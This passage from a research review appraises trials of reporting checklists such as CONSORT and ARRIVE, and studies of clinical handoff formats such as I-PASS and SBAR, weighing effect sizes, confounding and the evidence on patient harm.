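No manuscript in either group met all 38 parts of the guideline, which was the main outcome. That was a very demanding standard, but the request also made little difference to the median manuscript, which met 39.5% of the applicable parts with the request and 36.8% without it. Only the reporting of how the animals were kept improved significantly. Details such as food, temperature and hours of light appeared in 74.1% of manuscripts with the request and 52.1% without it. A laboratory can add these facts in a minute or two without embarrassment. Only 0.9% of manuscripts with the request, and 1.5% of those without it, covered all four features that matter most for judging bias: randomisation, blinded assessment, sample size and excluded animals.

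Most authors did respond to the email, and 301 of the 332 accepted manuscripts in the request group came with a completed checklist. A completed checklist is thus poor evidence of a complete report. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (2023) examined 250 animal studies from 2018. Eighteen papers claimed to comply with ARRIVE, but none came close to complying. Three of the papers included a checklist, and the researchers found inconsistencies between the checklists and the papers. Some authors had marked the animals' health status or welfare assessments as "not relevant".

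A checklist might work better if it were tailored to the trial. A trial that randomises whole hospitals to a form of physiotherapy, for instance, needs the main CONSORT list combined with at least two extensions. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of a website that combines the lists for authors. Forty-six journals sent authors to the site while they were revising their manuscripts, and the control group got only a tool for drawing the flow diagram. The researchers scored 197 revised manuscripts on the items they considered most important and most often badly reported. Authors with the customised list reported 51% of these items and the control group reported 47%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

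Authors and checkers both have to choose the right list before they can find a missing item, and the trial showed that this step can go wrong. The researchers had to exclude 127 further manuscripts that authors or journals had registered, mostly because the manuscripts did not report a randomised trial. Among authors who did have a randomised trial to report, more than a fifth picked the wrong extensions or missed one that applied.

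Journals can also ask peer reviewers to check for missing items. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials in which reviewers received an email that briefly explained ten important, often neglected items and asked them to check each one and request whatever was missing. In the first trial, with seven journals and 243 published trial reports, authors adequately reported 69.3% of the ten CONSORT items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they had not. In the second, with 178 published trial protocols and ten SPIRIT items, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

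### Checking the manuscript and prompting the author

In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) tested having a person check manuscripts for completeness. Their trial at the journal BMJ Open included 24 manuscripts, all with a CONSORT checklist completed by the authors. For 12 of them, Blanco, a PhD student who knew CONSORT well, used the checklist to find the passages on eight core items and compared them with the guidance. He then wrote specific requests, with examples of good reporting, which the editor sent to the authors along with the usual reviews. The researchers' sample request is hard to misunderstand. Authors have to specify who was blinded, not just state that the trial was double-blind, which is the same gap as in the painkiller report from the first section.

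After revision, two assessors who did not know which manuscripts had been checked counted how many of the eight items each manuscript reported adequately. The average was 7.01 with the check and 5.68 without it. After adjusting for starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items. Six of the nine checked manuscripts that went through revision reached the full score. Among the nine unchecked manuscripts, three improved slightly, and the only one with a full score had started with it.

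The sample is tiny, and the main analysis makes an odd assumption. The journal rejected three manuscripts in each group, so these had no revised version to score. The researchers gave each one a score of eight minus its starting score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported trial is a success for the editor. A manuscript that started with two good items therefore counts as having six. Excluding the rejected manuscripts gives averages of 7.45 with the check and 5.90 without it, which are easier to interpret and slightly more favourable to the check. The difference disappears only under the worst-case assumption that the rejected manuscripts would not have improved with the check but would have reached full marks without it, which is hard to believe given how little the other unchecked manuscripts improved.

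A bigger problem is that other journals may not be able to do the same. One motivated specialist did all the checking, which took him an average of 87 minutes per manuscript, or about 11 minutes per item. At that rate, checking a manuscript against the 42 lines of CONSORT 2025 would take more than seven hours. Many editors are also reluctant to give the job to peer reviewers, because they fear that reviewers looking for missing items will comment less on whether the study is important or new.

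Authors can also get prompts before they start writing. Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial*, tested COBWEB, a tool that shows the relevant CONSORT item above each text box, with bullet points on what to include and an example. Each of 41 students in Paris received the protocol of a real trial and had four hours to write six parts of the methods section, using the tool for three parts chosen at random. Assessors scored the text from 0 to 10 by looking for keywords specified in advance for each protocol.

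| Part of the methods section | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Trial design | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Randomisation | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Participants | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Treatments | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Blinding | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Outcomes | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| All parts | 7.1 | 5.0 |

The differences for blinding and outcomes could be due to chance. The researchers also scored the published articles on the same trials, which averaged about 5.4. That is roughly what the students scored without the tool and clearly less than they scored with it, even though many more people had presumably worked on most of the published articles than on the students' drafts.

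This is an impressive result for half a day's writing, but the conditions were favourable. The students had no reason to hide anything and no word limit, and they knew they were taking part in an exercise on good reporting. The scoring also followed the same guidance as the tool, so a student who answered every prompt was bound to score well. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the fuller sections may have been harder to read, which they did not measure.

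Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tested whether templates helped researchers report their own studies more completely. Half of the participants received a Word document with the items of the appropriate guideline built into the headings, and the others received only a recommendation to use that guideline. The team sought 206 participants and recruited 130, but 93 of them dropped out or sent nothing usable. In the remaining 37 manuscripts, authors completely reported 57% of the items with the template and 50% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but a trial this small could easily have missed a useful effect.

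### Why some of these measures worked

The trials used different items and scoring rules, so the levels in the following table cannot be compared across rows. The differences roughly indicate the size of each effect.

| What the journal or researchers added | Manuscripts analysed | Items reported with it | Without it | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
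| Request for a completed ARRIVE checklist | 672 | 39.5% (median) | 36.8% (median) | 2.7 |
| Customised CONSORT checklist at revision | 197 | 51% | 47% | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| Email to peer reviewers, CONSORT items | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Email to peer reviewers, SPIRIT items | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Article template for researchers | 37 | 57% | 50% | 7 (−5 to 18) |
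| Writing tool for students | 41 | 71% | 50% | 21 (15 to 27) |
| Specialist's check of eight items | 24 | 88% | 71% | 18 (4 to 32) |

The measures that only showed people a list raised completeness by a few points at best. The interval for the email on CONSORT items has an upper limit of 8 points, so such a reminder very probably does not achieve the 18-point gain from the specialist's check. The interval for article templates includes both no effect and an effect as large as the specialist's.

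In the two trials with large gains, authors learned exactly what they had to supply, at a time when they were going to write or rewrite the passage anyway. With a general checklist, authors have to find their own gaps, and most probably think they have none. Like speakers in a handoff, they already know the missing information, so someone else can more easily notice that it is missing.

The other explanation is that authors respond to enforcement. They may fear rejection if they ignore an editor's numbered requests, but have less reason to fear it if they ignore a checklist that nobody reads. The student trial suggests that enforcement isn't necessary, since nobody could reject the students' work, although the students were being watched. Non-randomised evidence from journals that changed their policies also points towards enforcement. Blanco and colleagues cite a dental journal where reporting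 improved markedly once editors helped with checking. Hair and colleagues cite ten Nature journals that made a checklist compulsory at the first revision, after which reporting improved more than at comparable journals. A compulsory checklist may therefore sometimes work, perhaps where authors badly want to be published and expect someone to check it.

Expert checks have not always had a large effect. In an earlier trial that Blanco and colleagues describe, a statistician reviewed manuscripts against reporting guidelines, and the benefit was smaller than the investigators had expected. A journal that hires a checker may therefore not gain 18 points.

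### How complete reports are now

He and colleagues' 2025 study had experts assess 150 trial reports, and they found 69.7% compliance. Speich and colleagues found a similar 66.6% without reminders, although they chose items that authors often neglect. The drafts that Struthers and colleagues collected between 2021 and 2023 were less complete, with 50% of items fully reported in the control group. The writers had not yet submitted them to a journal, and only five of the 37 manuscripts reported randomised trials. Thirteen were systematic reviews, which the assessors marked against PRISMA, but the numbers were too small for a separate analysis.

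The same documents can get very different completeness scores depending on how assessors treat partly reported items. Struthers and colleagues first counted such items as missing. When they counted them as reported, the control group's figure rose from 50% to 71%. In the trial on protocols, authors without reminded reviewers reported 45.6% of the ten items when an item counted only if every part was reported, and 68.7% when each part counted separately.

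An average also hides which items are missing. Hopewell and colleagues, in their paper on WebCONSORT, cite figures for 616 trials indexed in December 2006:

- 75% of reports did not explain how the investigators concealed the allocation;
- 66% did not explain how they generated the random sequence;
- 56% gave no calculation of the sample size;
- 47% did not define the primary outcome.

These figures are old, and the first two have probably improved most, judging by the ratings that Rademaker and colleagues collected. The BMJ Open manuscripts from 2018 and 2019 provide more recent figures for eight core items, including the random sequence, concealment, blinding and losses of participants. Before peer review, the manuscripts adequately reported an average of 4.6 of the eight items (58%), even though all of them came with a completed CONSORT checklist.

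In animal research, compliance is much lower. Of the manuscripts in the PLOS ONE trial for which no checklist was requested, 29% stated whether the researchers had assigned animals at random, 19% reported on blinded assessment, 13% on excluded animals and 3.5% on how the researchers chose the number of animals. Assessors also had trouble answering some of the guideline's questions consistently. Their kappa was 0.90 on whether the title named the species, but −0.03 on whether the authors had specified the unit of analysis. That is no better than chance, so any compliance figure for the unit-of-analysis question is unreliable.

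### From a missing item to a patient

People want complete reports because incomplete ones might lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment, though several things have to go wrong in turn for this to happen. Suppose the report of a trial of a new knee operation does not describe allocation concealment. A systematic reviewer then has to rate the risk of bias as unclear. The reviewer may give a sound trial too little weight if the investigators did conceal the allocation, or trust an inflated result if they did not. A committee uses the review to recommend the operation or advise against it, surgeons follow the recommendation, and some patients end up worse off.

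Studies have documented well that authors often leave items out and that Cochrane reviewers often cannot judge the risk of bias as a result. Evidence also links missing items to exaggerated results. Besides the findings on concealment in clinical trials, Hair and colleagues cite studies in which animal experiments with poorly reported methods showed larger effects. But these are associations, and Rademaker and colleagues note that many trials whose reports lacked information about blinding had used it.

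Some omissions cause harm more directly. If a report doesn't explain how to carry out an operation, the trial is of little use to surgeons even if its result is correct. Barnes and colleagues cite research in which more than 30% of trial reports did not describe the treatment well enough for others to repeat it. Missing numbers can also force reviewers to leave a trial out of a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials. Speich and colleagues mention this problem but do not estimate how often it changes the combined result.

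The effects of fuller reports on readers and patients are largely unmeasured. The Cochrane and BMJ reviews and all of these randomised trials measured what reports contained, but none tested whether readers of fuller reports judged the trials described more accurately, chose different treatments or had healthier patients. A fuller report does not improve the trial, so patients can benefit only if somebody reads the added information and acts on it. That information cannot help if it is false or misleading, as when authors switch outcomes in a paper that otherwise follows the checklist.

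An effect on patients would be hard to detect even if it existed. In an invented example, an editor receives 100 trial reports that do not mention allocation concealment and gets a sentence about it added to 60. If 40 of those 60 trials turn out to have concealed the allocation properly, the new information should lower readers' trust in the other 20. Perhaps two of those 20 concern a treatment whose recommendation depends on that one trial. A large gain in completeness could therefore change only a handful of decisions, though these might still matter a great deal to the patients concerned.

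A more practical experiment would give doctors or guideline committees either the original or the completed report of the same trial and compare only their conclusions. The existing trials were not designed to measure even this effect on decisions. When Speich and colleagues tried to register theirs, trial registries including ClinicalTrials.gov at first refused because it did not measure a health outcome in individuals.

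## Have structured handoffs reduced errors and harm to patients?

Unlike researchers who tested reporting checklists, those who study handoffs have counted medical errors and injuries, mostly by comparing rates before and after a hospital adopted I-PASS or SBAR. In the best-known study, preventable harm fell by almost a third. But the hospitals in that study introduced the I-PASS template together with training, observation and feedback, so nobody can isolate the template's own effect.

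### The nine-hospital study of I-PASS

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) covers junior doctors on children's wards at nine teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada. Researchers recorded errors for six months, the hospitals spent the next six months introducing the programme, and the researchers then recorded errors for six more months, at the same time of year as in the first period. The programme had seven parts:

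- the I-PASS headings, for spoken and written handoffs;
- a two-hour workshop on teamwork and handoff technique;
- an hour of role play;
- a computer module for private study;
- training for the senior doctors who supervised the handoffs;
- forms that these senior doctors used to observe handoffs and give feedback;
- a campaign to change habits, with a logo and posters.

The hospitals also built the headings into the software that doctors used to write their handoffs.

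To find errors, a research nurse at each hospital reviewed the ward's records and orders five days a week. The nurse also read incident reports and collected accounts from the ward's nurses and junior doctors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from. A medical error is a preventable failure in care, whether or not it hurts anyone. An adverse event is harm that results from medical care, and it is preventable if an error caused it. If a child with no known allergy reacts badly to a drug, for instance, the event is usually non-preventable.

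| Rate per 100 admissions | Before (5,516 admissions) | After (5,224 admissions) |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Near misses and harmless errors | 19.7 | 15.5 |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%, and both changes are very unlikely to be due to chance. There were 1.4 fewer preventable adverse events per 100 admissions. If the programme caused the whole difference, a children's ward with 1,000 admissions a year would avoid about 14 such events.

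All 14 handoff elements that researchers measured appeared more often after the programme. The researchers checked written handoffs for nine elements, such as illness severity, contingency plans, allergies and medications, and recordings of spoken handoffs for five, including the receiver's synthesis. For some elements, a statement that there was nothing to do or that the doctor expected no problems counted, but leaving the element out did not. CONSORT 2025 applies the same rule to several of its items. The standard for the patient summary was looser because a summary with three of its five components counted as present.

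Spoken handoffs were fuller after the programme but took about as long, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before. Junior doctors spent about as much time with patients and families as they had before.

### Could something else explain the fall?

All nine hospitals adopted the programme, so the study has no control group. The researchers staggered the starting dates and compared the same seasons before and after adoption, and the children in the two periods were similar in age and medical complexity. Even so, the hospitals might have become safer for some other reason.

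The non-preventable adverse events help test some of the rival explanations, because better handoffs should hardly affect them. If the children had been healthier in the second period, or if the research nurses had searched the records less carefully, non-preventable events should have fallen along with the preventable ones. Their rate barely changed, and a rough calculation from the published rates gives a 95% confidence interval from a 25% fall to a 17% rise. A change of this kind is therefore unlikely to explain the whole 30% fall in preventable events, although a smaller one could have contributed.

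This check doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, closer supervision of junior doctors would also reduce preventable events and leave the number of non-preventable ones unchanged. The check is also weak for near misses and harmless errors, which made up four-fifths of all errors in the first period. Researchers depend partly on staff to notice and report these, and doctors who have just been through a safety campaign may report more or fewer of them. However, the doctors answered the surveys equally often in both periods, about 93% of the time.

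A later study, of a version of I-PASS that brings families into the daily ward round, does worse on the same check. *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*, a systematic review by McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025), gives its results. Harmful errors at seven hospitals fell by 38%, from 20.7 to 12.9 per 1,000 patient days, while non-preventable adverse events fell by 59%, from 12.6 to 5.2. The programme may have prevented some harm that was classed as non-preventable, but it is at least as likely that something else lowered the amount of harm that researchers recorded.

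In the nine-hospital study, the two doctors who classified incidents often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.47 on whether an incident was an adverse event, a lesser error or neither, and 0.44 on whether an adverse event was preventable. They settled disagreements by discussion. Because they did not know which period each incident came from, their mistakes should have affected both periods about equally, which would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. But another pair of doctors might have found quite different rates, so the figure of one event per 71 admissions is imprecise. The disagreement also weakens the comparison with non-preventable events, since some events classified as non-preventable were probably preventable.

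The nurses who scored the handoffs knew which period each one came from, and may have expected the later ones to be better. This matters little for checking whether a document lists the patient's allergies, but could matter more for scoring the synthesis, which required judging how much correction the receiver needed.

Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. Of the other three, one had a decrease that could be due to chance, and two had slight increases. Handoffs at all three included illness severity and contingency plans more often than before, so more complete handoffs did not reliably reduce errors.

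Most of the overall fall in errors came from two hospitals. They started with by far the highest rates, 54.0 and 56.3 errors per 100 admissions, which dropped to 29.8 and 39.8. If every hospital had kept its earlier rate, there would have been about 1,260 errors in the second period instead of 981, and these two hospitals account for two-thirds of the difference. The other seven together had about 12% fewer errors than they would have had at their earlier rates. An unusually high rate tends to fall in the next period even without an intervention, so this may explain part of the result.

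Some of the changes by type of error are also puzzling. Medication errors, which were about half of all errors at the start, fell from 12.0 to 11.1 per 100 admissions, a difference that could be due to chance. Written handoffs included medication lists more often after the programme, but this did not clearly reduce medication errors. Perhaps most of these errors happened when someone prescribed or prepared a drug, and had nothing to do with a handoff. Errors in taking a history or examining the patient fell from 43 to none. Better handoffs are very unlikely to have eliminated such errors at nine hospitals, so people may have begun to label them differently. About 40% of the total decrease was in the category "other and multifactorial", which gives little idea of how handoffs might have helped.

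Despite these limits, the study is good evidence that the wards became safer. It is large, the fall in preventable harm is well beyond what chance would plausibly explain, and the doctors who classified the incidents did not know which period each one came from. It is weaker evidence that the handoff programme caused the improvement.

### I-PASS in other hospitals

The developers next tried the programme on adult wards and in smaller hospitals. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes its introduction at 32 hospitals, including 12 community hospitals, which a committee picked from 80 applicants. Two outside doctors with experience of I-PASS mentored each of the 32 hospitals, holding monthly calls with the local leaders and visiting once.

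This study relied on junior doctors' reports rather than patients' records. Each month, the researchers asked the doctors how many patients had been harmed by a problematic handoff during their last stretch on the ward, typically two to four weeks. Reported major harms fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year of work, and minor harms from 17.5 to 9.3, a 47% fall in each.

The share of observation sessions in which doctors usually or always covered all five headings rose from 20% to 66% for spoken handoffs and from 10% to 74% for written ones. The observers were senior doctors recruited as champions of the programme, so they were unlikely to be neutral.

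The survey is a much weaker measure of harm than the earlier study's record searches, because doctors could report a harm only if they knew about it and blamed the handoff. After a year of workshops, posters and feedback, doctors may have become less inclined to blame handoffs, which would lower reported harm even if actual harm hadn't changed. They may also have become more alert to bad handoffs, which would raise it. According to McCarthy and colleagues, only 59% of doctors responded. Starmer and colleagues disclose that six of them own shares in a company that trains hospitals to use I-PASS, although they designed the study before the company existed and left the analysis to statisticians with no stake in the company.

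An orthopaedic study gives some reason to distrust staff impressions. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, adapted I-PASS for two trauma centres. Staff there had complained of poor communication about antibiotics and blood thinners after operations, so the team added both to the template. They put the template into the electronic record and emailed instructions to everyone, followed by reminders. After 18 months, eight of the nine elements measured appeared significantly more often than before.

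The team compared 1,012 patients from before the change with 972 from after it. They found no significant difference in readmissions within 30 or 90 days, urinary infections, blood clots, surgical wound infections, or delirium. Yet 60% of the staff who answered a survey believed the template had reduced errors and near misses.

The staff could still be right, because the study had little chance of detecting a benefit. If the template had worked as well as the whole programme seemed to in the nine-hospital study, the 972 later patients would have had about 14 fewer preventable adverse events. Only some of these would have led to a readmission or an infection, and both have many causes besides handoffs. Stenquist and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their programme may have been too limited to affect outcomes. They could not afford research nurses to search for errors, as the earlier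 study had.

Hospitals' own incident reports are a cheap alternative, but they are hard to interpret. In the studies McCarthy and colleagues list, one family medicine service went from 6.0 to 2.2 reported errors per 100 admissions after it adopted I-PASS, while the number of reported errors at another rose from six to ten. A programme that encourages staff to talk about safety can easily increase reporting even when care has not become more dangerous.

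### Randomised trials

Only four of the 13 studies in the review by McCarthy and colleagues were randomised. Two of them tested I-PASS, and neither found a significant effect on patients.

| Setting | Format | Outcome | With the format | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six children's intensive care units in Argentina | I-PASS | Preventable adverse events per 1,000 hospital days | 60.4 | 60.4 |
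| The same units | I-PASS | All adverse events per 1,000 hospital days | 93.7 | 86.0 |
| Eight adult intensive care units in the United States | Adapted I-PASS | Length of stay in intensive care | 7.3 days | 7.5 days |
| The same units | Adapted I-PASS | Patients who needed a breathing tube again within 24 hours | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Nine medical teams at a Canadian hospital | iHAND and SIGNOUT? | Patients with a preventable adverse event | 0.8% | 1.5% |
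| The same teams | iHAND and SIGNOUT? | Patients with any medical error | 4.8% | 4.1% |

McCarthy and colleagues suggest that such trials might miss a real benefit because outcomes like length of stay respond only slightly to better handoffs, and because hospitals outside the original team may have left out parts of the programme. This is a fair defence of I-PASS in the American trial, but a weaker one in the Argentine trial, which counted preventable adverse events, the same kind of outcome that fell by 30% in the nine-hospital study. The Argentine programme also included a workshop, role play, a self-study module and senior doctors who observed handoffs.

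The Argentine result doesn't refute the earlier study, though. The trial included only 1,465 patients, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Intensive care staff also watch their patients constantly and may notice an omission before it causes harm, whereas on an ordinary ward at night it might go unnoticed for hours.

The Canadian trial tested two other handoff formats, and its results were mixed. If its groups were of similar size, about five patients had a preventable adverse event with the formats and about nine without them, which is far too few to draw a conclusion.

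The fourth trial took place on seven intensive care wards in Germany. Doctors used a version of SBAR on a tablet computer during some periods, and a checklist on the same tablet covering topics such as vaccinations, insurance and contact persons during others. Both groups therefore had a new device, a list to work through and the feeling of taking part in a study, and differed mainly in the list's content. Among 1,038 admissions, deaths, length of stay and readmission to intensive care did not differ significantly. These outcomes are coarse, and the doctors received only brief instructions, but few other studies come so close to testing a template by itself.

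### SBAR

More studies have examined SBAR than I-PASS, but most of them are weaker. In *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety*, Müller, Jürgens and colleagues (2018) found 11 SBAR studies that measured patient outcomes. They excluded any study in which SBAR was a minor part of a larger programme. Eight studies only compared results before and after SBAR was introduced, and just one was randomised. The reviewers rated nine as weak in quality.

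The 11 studies measured 26 outcomes. Eight improved significantly, six did not change significantly, and one appeared to get worse. For the other 11, the researchers described an improvement but reported no statistical test, so these may be just ordinary fluctuation.

Only five of the studies concerned handoffs, and four of these reported an improvement. In an anaesthesia department, the share of incident reports that involved communication errors fell from 31% to 11%. Another hospital recorded 11% fewer deaths, 65% fewer adverse events and 83% fewer bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics. Preventing these infections depends largely on hygiene rather than handoffs, so the hospital was probably making other changes at the same time. The fifth study found no benefit, but it recorded only one serious event in total, which is too few to detect a benefit.

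The evidence is better for telephone calls in which a nurse asks a doctor to act. In the randomised trial, nurses in nursing homes used SBAR to call doctors about patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose needs frequent adjustment. Their patients' blood values were in the target range 4.5% more of the time than in the control homes, but preventable harm from warfarin did not differ significantly.

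After nurses at one hospital began using SBAR to report deteriorating patients, unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions. Admissions to intensive care rose from 13.1 to 14.8 per 1,000. Müller and colleagues list both changes as improvements, which makes sense if doctors were moving patients to intensive care in time to save them. But this was another before-and-after study, and the results of such studies are not always replicated. One study in nursing homes found fewer avoidable hospital admissions over six months, while a similar 20-month study found no change. The reviewers wonder whether staff gradually stopped using SBAR.

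Staff may never have used SBAR much on the ward, even after learning it. McCarthy and colleagues draw on a second review of 28 SBAR studies up to October 2020, which examined how faithfully people followed the format. Researchers usually measured this by scoring recordings for the elements of SBAR. Three of the four classroom studies found large gains (a relative increase of more than 40%), while all five studies in real clinical settings found small or moderate gains.

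None of the studies in that review that reported clinical outcomes also measured whether staff followed SBAR or communicated more clearly. Without those measurements, a reader cannot tell whether a benefit came from SBAR, or whether a lack of benefit means that SBAR failed or that staff did not use it. The review found better patient outcomes only where SBAR came with an intensive programme, such as scores that warn of deterioration and teams that respond to them.

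### How reviewers grade the evidence

McCarthy and colleagues have moderate certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and adverse events, and low certainty that SBAR does. They rated the evidence using GRADE, a standard system, in a version adapted for patient safety research. The evidence for I-PASS started with a low rating because most of the studies were not randomised. The reviewers raised it for reasons including a convincing theory of how I-PASS works, the success of similar measures in fields such as air travel, and good descriptions of how hospitals introduced it.

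The higher rating thus depends partly on how plausible it is that a doctor who knows about a danger will handle it better. This is certainly plausible, but the reviewers also point out that the evidence for better outcomes comes almost entirely from the developers, and that studies elsewhere with stronger designs more often found no benefit. Someone who gives more weight to the Argentine trial could reasonably leave the rating at low.

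The developers are more confident. In *I-PASS Reduces Harm and Improves Communication*, Christopher Landrigan, one of the leaders of the nine-hospital study, says the programme reduces harmful errors by 30% to 50%, "almost no matter what the setting", provided that hospitals implement it effectively. That condition makes the claim hard to test, because its defenders can always attribute a disappointing result to poor implementation.

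Several newer projects have measured how staff use the formats or what they think of them:

- *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine* followed a hospital in Sudan through three rounds of training and observation. Doctors mentioned illness severity in 21.6% of handoffs in the first round and in more than two-thirds in the second.
- *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* reports similar gains at another Sudanese hospital.
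- *From Emails to EMR* covers palliative care staff at a cancer centre, who replaced emailed handoffs with I-PASS. They rated the new handoffs as more accurate, and put the time per patient at 1.7 minutes instead of 3.0.

*Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a study of three children's wards in China that included safety indicators. The nurses already used SBAR, and the hospital replaced the routine version with an electronic one that included a score for detecting deterioration, so the study cannot show what SBAR itself achieves. It also compares January to March with June to August, and children tend to be in hospital for different illnesses in winter and summer.

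Most of this research concerns junior doctors or nurses in teaching hospitals. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* tested the format with experienced hospital doctors and leaves open whether they will keep using it.

### Template or training?

A before-and-after comparison of the I-PASS programme cannot separate the effect of the handoff format from the effects of the training and observation introduced at the same time. For example, a junior doctor who has gone through the programme may begin to tell the night doctor what to do if a child's breathing gets worse. The format's heading for contingencies may have prompted this, but the doctor may also have learned it in the role play, or done it because a senior colleague was listening with a form in hand.

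In a smaller study before they devised I-PASS, the same team tested a programme with a different set of headings, called SIGNOUT?, at one children's hospital. McCarthy and colleagues report that errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions and preventable adverse events from 3.3 to 1.5, both larger relative falls than with I-PASS. If the programme was responsible both times, the exact headings may not matter much. The hospital had also moved handoffs to a quiet, private room and combined several handoffs into one, and either change could have prevented errors without any template.

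SBAR studies have the same problem, even those in which SBAR was the main intervention. Of the 11 that Müller and colleagues reviewed, seven included an educational programme and six added posters, pocket cards or telephone stickers. *When teamwork is not enough*, a paper on hospital handoffs and teamwork, argues that SBAR and I-PASS generally need training, coaching, support from leaders and continued monitoring to become routine.

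In the orthopaedic study, a template changed what doctors wrote without workshops or role play, although the team did send reminders and contact people who failed to use it. Authors who only received a reporting checklist improved much less, perhaps because the orthopaedic template, like the writing tool for students in Paris, showed people the headings as they wrote. Where the prompt appears may therefore matter as much as the amount of training.

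A hospital can give a language model the I-PASS headings for writing handoffs, but the workshop, the campaign and most of the other parts of the programme were designed to change how people behave. The receiver's synthesis also requires a second person. The 30% fall in preventable harm followed the full programme, so it does not show how much the headings alone would reduce harm in AI-written handoffs.

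A randomised trial could separate the effects of the headings and the training by assigning wards to one, the other, both or neither, but it would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4.7 to 3.3 preventable adverse events per 100 admissions, researchers would need roughly 3,200 admissions in each of the two groups compared. If the headings produced only half that fall, detecting it would take about 14,000 admissions per group. Randomising whole wards would raise these numbers further, because patients on the same ward share staff and routines, so each additional patient provides less new information.

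## What do fixed templates leave out, and do they push it aside?

Critics of templates make two different claims. One is that templates have gaps, with no item for some of the information that matters. The other is that templates displace information, so that people who use one become less likely to notice or mention whatever falls outside it. In the invented handoff from the first section, Mrs Lindqvist will accept a head scan if somebody phones her daughter. Neither SBAR nor I-PASS has a heading for that, so both have a gap. The template would displace this information only if the day doctor would have mentioned the daughter in ordinary conversation but forgot to while working through the headings.

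If a template only has gaps, a hospital that adopts it is no worse off than before and can add items later, as the CONSORT developers have done. But if using a template also leads people to omit information they would otherwise have recorded, each new item could lead them to omit more. Researchers can find gaps by comparing a template with what turned out to matter. To detect displacement, they have to document the same cases with and without the template and count the information that no item covers. Most studies count only the information that the items cover, so they can't detect displacement.

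### What else a handoff does

Patterson and Wears (2010), in *Patient handoffs*, reviewed about 400 articles and distinguished seven purposes of a handoff. Passing on information is the most common in the literature and the one that a list of headings serves best. But a speaker also draws attention to whatever is unusual about a patient, such as an allergy to the antibiotic doctors would normally prescribe. The conversation reveals the speaker's reasoning, which gives the receiver a chance to spot a wrong assumption. It also transfers responsibility and authority for the patient. The remaining purposes concern the relationship between the two people, the wider network of staff, and the customs of the ward.

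Besides passing on information, an I-PASS handoff lets the receiver question the speaker's reasoning during the synthesis, and its action list makes clear who is responsible for each task. A written handoff with the same headings still includes the action list, but it leaves out the conversation in which the receiver can ask questions.

Bergman (2015) warns that standardised tools may miss information about expected events that comes out only in face-to-face conversation. *The limits of checklists* (2014) argues that structured tools suit some activities but are much less useful when people have to make sense of a complex, ambiguous situation.

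Ambe, Brown and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Clinical Handover as Craft, Not Checklist*, based on two years of fieldwork with the staff of a large emergency department. They found that clinicians shape a patient's story for the person who will hear it. A triage nurse, a doctor at the bedside and a specialist on the telephone know different things and have different decisions to make. A handover can therefore cover every category on a template without creating a shared understanding, and skipping a category can make it safer. Ambe and colleagues accept that templates give novices a useful starting point, but object to treating them as the gold standard.

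The article makes a convincing case that handoff templates have gaps, but it is an opinion piece and doesn't count how often the gaps matter. Its examples also don't show that templates push aside what they leave out. Catchpole (2015) comes closer to that claim, suggesting that checklists may encourage "mindless" checking and discourage people from thinking about the task as a whole.

*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* gives a more mixed account of a template tried at an American hospital. Staff used the written template only 45% of the time, and stopped when the project ended. One doctor said the team's real handover of any patient who worried them took place in chat messages. The information was still passed on, but anyone who checked only the completed templates would have missed it. However, some of the 13 people interviewed said the project had made them think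 harder about what the night staff needed to know, so the template does not seem to have replaced thought for them.

### Omissions in an open text box

A template with very broad headings has few gaps, because almost anything fits somewhere. *Assessing Provider-Generated Free-Text Quality in EHR-Integrated Handoff Notes* (Arsoniadis, Skube and colleagues, 2017) studied such a template at a teaching hospital. The electronic record supplied test results and vital signs automatically, and doctors typed the rest into two boxes, "Patient Summary" and "To-Do". Two doctors compared 368 of these handoff notes with the day's progress notes, orders and test results.

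The notes contained 635 errors in total, and 65% of the notes had at least one. Of these errors, 54% were omissions about the plan, 32% were omissions about the assessment or diagnosis, and 14% were false or outdated statements, such as the wrong antibiotic. In one example of omissions, a patient developed a blood clot in a deep vein on the fourth day and started a heparin drip, and the handoff note could leave out either fact.

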